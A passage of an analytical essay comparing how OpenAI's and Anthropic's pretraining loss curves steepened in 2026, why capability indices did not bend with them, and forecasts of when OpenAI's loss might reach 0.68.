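Anthropic's curve also steepens in 2026, but later and less than OpenAI's. Its loss fell by about 0.020 a year from March 2023 to April 2026, with a flat stretch between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From April to November 2026 it fell roughly twice as fast, by about 0.043 a year. The figures show no break in February. Among released models, most of the drop came after August. Techkoll reports that METR also finds Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's and that METR attributes part of the difference to the years before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

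Percentages make the comparison fairer because a change of units multiplies every loss by the same number, which doesn't affect percentage changes. OpenAI's loss fell by about 2% a year before its bend, and Anthropic's by about 7%. Since then, both have fallen by about 17% a year, although Anthropic's rate is about 12% if we count only released models.

This favours gw's account. If OpenAI had been held back for two years and Anthropic had not, OpenAI should have the sharper bend, and it does. But catching up can't explain why Anthropic, with no comparable stall on record, also sped up. Some of the improvement at both companies probably has another cause, and we can't tell from the loss figures whether that cause is better methods or help from AI.

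Larger training runs are unlikely to be the main cause of the change at Anthropic. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, often far fewer. xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run, because algorithmic progress has been so fast. A forecaster who tracked only training compute would therefore have missed the change in loss.

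### Why the capability scores did not bend

If pretraining improved so much faster, capability arguably should have too. But neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), part of METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues, shows a change in trend in early 2026. Epoch AI found that the ECI's trend changed in 2024, with reasoning models. OpenAI's pretraining loss was hardly changing at that time.

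GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same pretraining loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining and so leaves pretraining loss unchanged. The scores of Anthropic's Sonnet models also rose, by 10.5 points, while their loss stayed constant.

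The opposite case is GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A legal or voluntary limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss sets a minimum for its capability but no maximum, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

Reinforcement learning can explain why scores rise while loss stays flat, but not why loss can fall steeply without scores rising faster. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower, or about 3.6 points for each 0.01 drop in loss. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points even with no further progress in reinforcement learning. The actual gain was 27 points in 19 months, or about 17 a year. The rate of 3.6 points is probably too high, since GPT-4.5 also benefited from nine months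 of other improvements, but even half that rate would leave almost none of the gain to reinforcement learning.

Three METR researchers offered a possible answer on 5 December. They hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the text a model writes while working through a problem. A model that uses its tokens well can score much higher on benchmarks without predicting text any better. On this view, OpenAI's progress came mainly from better use of tokens in some periods and from better prediction in others. Both the ECI and the MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so either kind of progress raises the score.

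Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's score rises by 14 points a year. In 2025, better use of tokens adds 12 points and lower loss adds two. In 2026, better use of tokens adds four and lower loss adds ten. The score would still rise in a straight line, even though the contribution from lower loss had grown fivefold.

The two sources of progress may well be connected, because a company divides its researchers and computers between pretraining and reinforcement learning. If they weren't, it would be odd for one to slow down just as the other sped up. OpenAI put much of its effort into reasoning models from 2024, while its pretraining stalled, and a return to pretraining could have slowed its work on reasoning. This tradeoff would make the straight line partly a result of fixed resources. METR's note is a hypothesis that was reviewed less thoroughly than its research reports, and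 METR has not yet shown that gains from token use slowed in 2026.

Ivanov's results support the idea that progress has two separate sources. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, the pretrained model's loss and the release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI scores. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half of the open-weight frontier's rise of 13.3 points a year, and the other half came with lower loss. Ivanov is unsure how far the finding applies to the leading companies' models.

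One way to test METR's hypothesis is to give models tasks that they must do without writing out any reasoning. If better prediction became the source of progress in 2026, scores on those tasks should start rising faster around February, even though the ECI did not. OpenAI has reported that the set of tasks its models can do without written reasoning grows as loss falls. This is encouraging, but finding a break would require a dated series of scores.

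A composite index can also hide abrupt changes in particular abilities. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Even a correct forecast of the loss curve would therefore have been a poor guide to when AI would start proving major theorems.

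The order was different again at Anthropic, where capability scores began rising faster around October 2025 and loss began falling faster mainly from April 2026. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of the scores with help from an AI model and found that they fit well with a jump when the large Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep. If that is right, some of the gain came at once from a better pretrained model and some came gradually afterwards. The chart has too few points to separate the two with much confidence.

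The arrival of reasoning models broke the trend in capability but left the loss curve almost flat. Whatever changed in pretraining in 2026 broke the trend in loss, while the capability curve stayed nearly straight. So a claim that a trend has survived a change of method is incomplete without the quantity being measured.

### Forecasting from nine months of data

How long the steep slope lasts matters because OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. The unreleased model was at 0.732 in November 2026. The table shows when OpenAI would reach 0.68 at different rates of decline.

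| Rate used | Yearly fall in loss | Loss reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's line before February 2026 | 0.022 | early 2029 |
| Average from GPT-3.5 to the unreleased model | 0.065 | about September 2027 |
| METR's line since February 2026 | 0.156 | about March 2027 |

The old rate already looks too slow. Extending it for a year from GPT-6.2 Astra gives a loss of 0.739 in November 2027, but OpenAI had a model with a lower loss before the year began. Unless the bend is an artefact, progress will probably settle somewhere between the other two rates.

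The long-run average is a sensible central forecast for now. It matches what the power law gives if OpenAI has been working through a backlog. The sequencing record also supports using the longer history. In October 2011, a sequencing forecast that included the slow Sanger years missed by a factor of 15, while one based only on the fast years missed by a factor of about 210. But AI forecasters who in early 2025 gave weight to the slower years underestimated what followed, so the forecast's margin of error should comfortably include the steep line. That line should get more weight if the next models keep to it.

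Three kinds of new data would be more useful than a few extra points on the same chart. Plotting loss against effective compute instead of time, as Raschka would like to see done with training operations, would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods. Testing OpenAI's models on ordinary prose would check the measurement. Losses from another company, such as Google, would show whether pretraining changed everywhere in 2026 or mostly at OpenAI.

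A pause in Anthropic's curve in early 2027 would be less informative, because the company has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks for safety reasons. The curve could flatten without any change in what the company's methods can do. For OpenAI, a model with a loss of 0.68 or lower by about March would be strong evidence against the idea that the company was only catching up. A loss still above 0.70 in the summer would support that idea.
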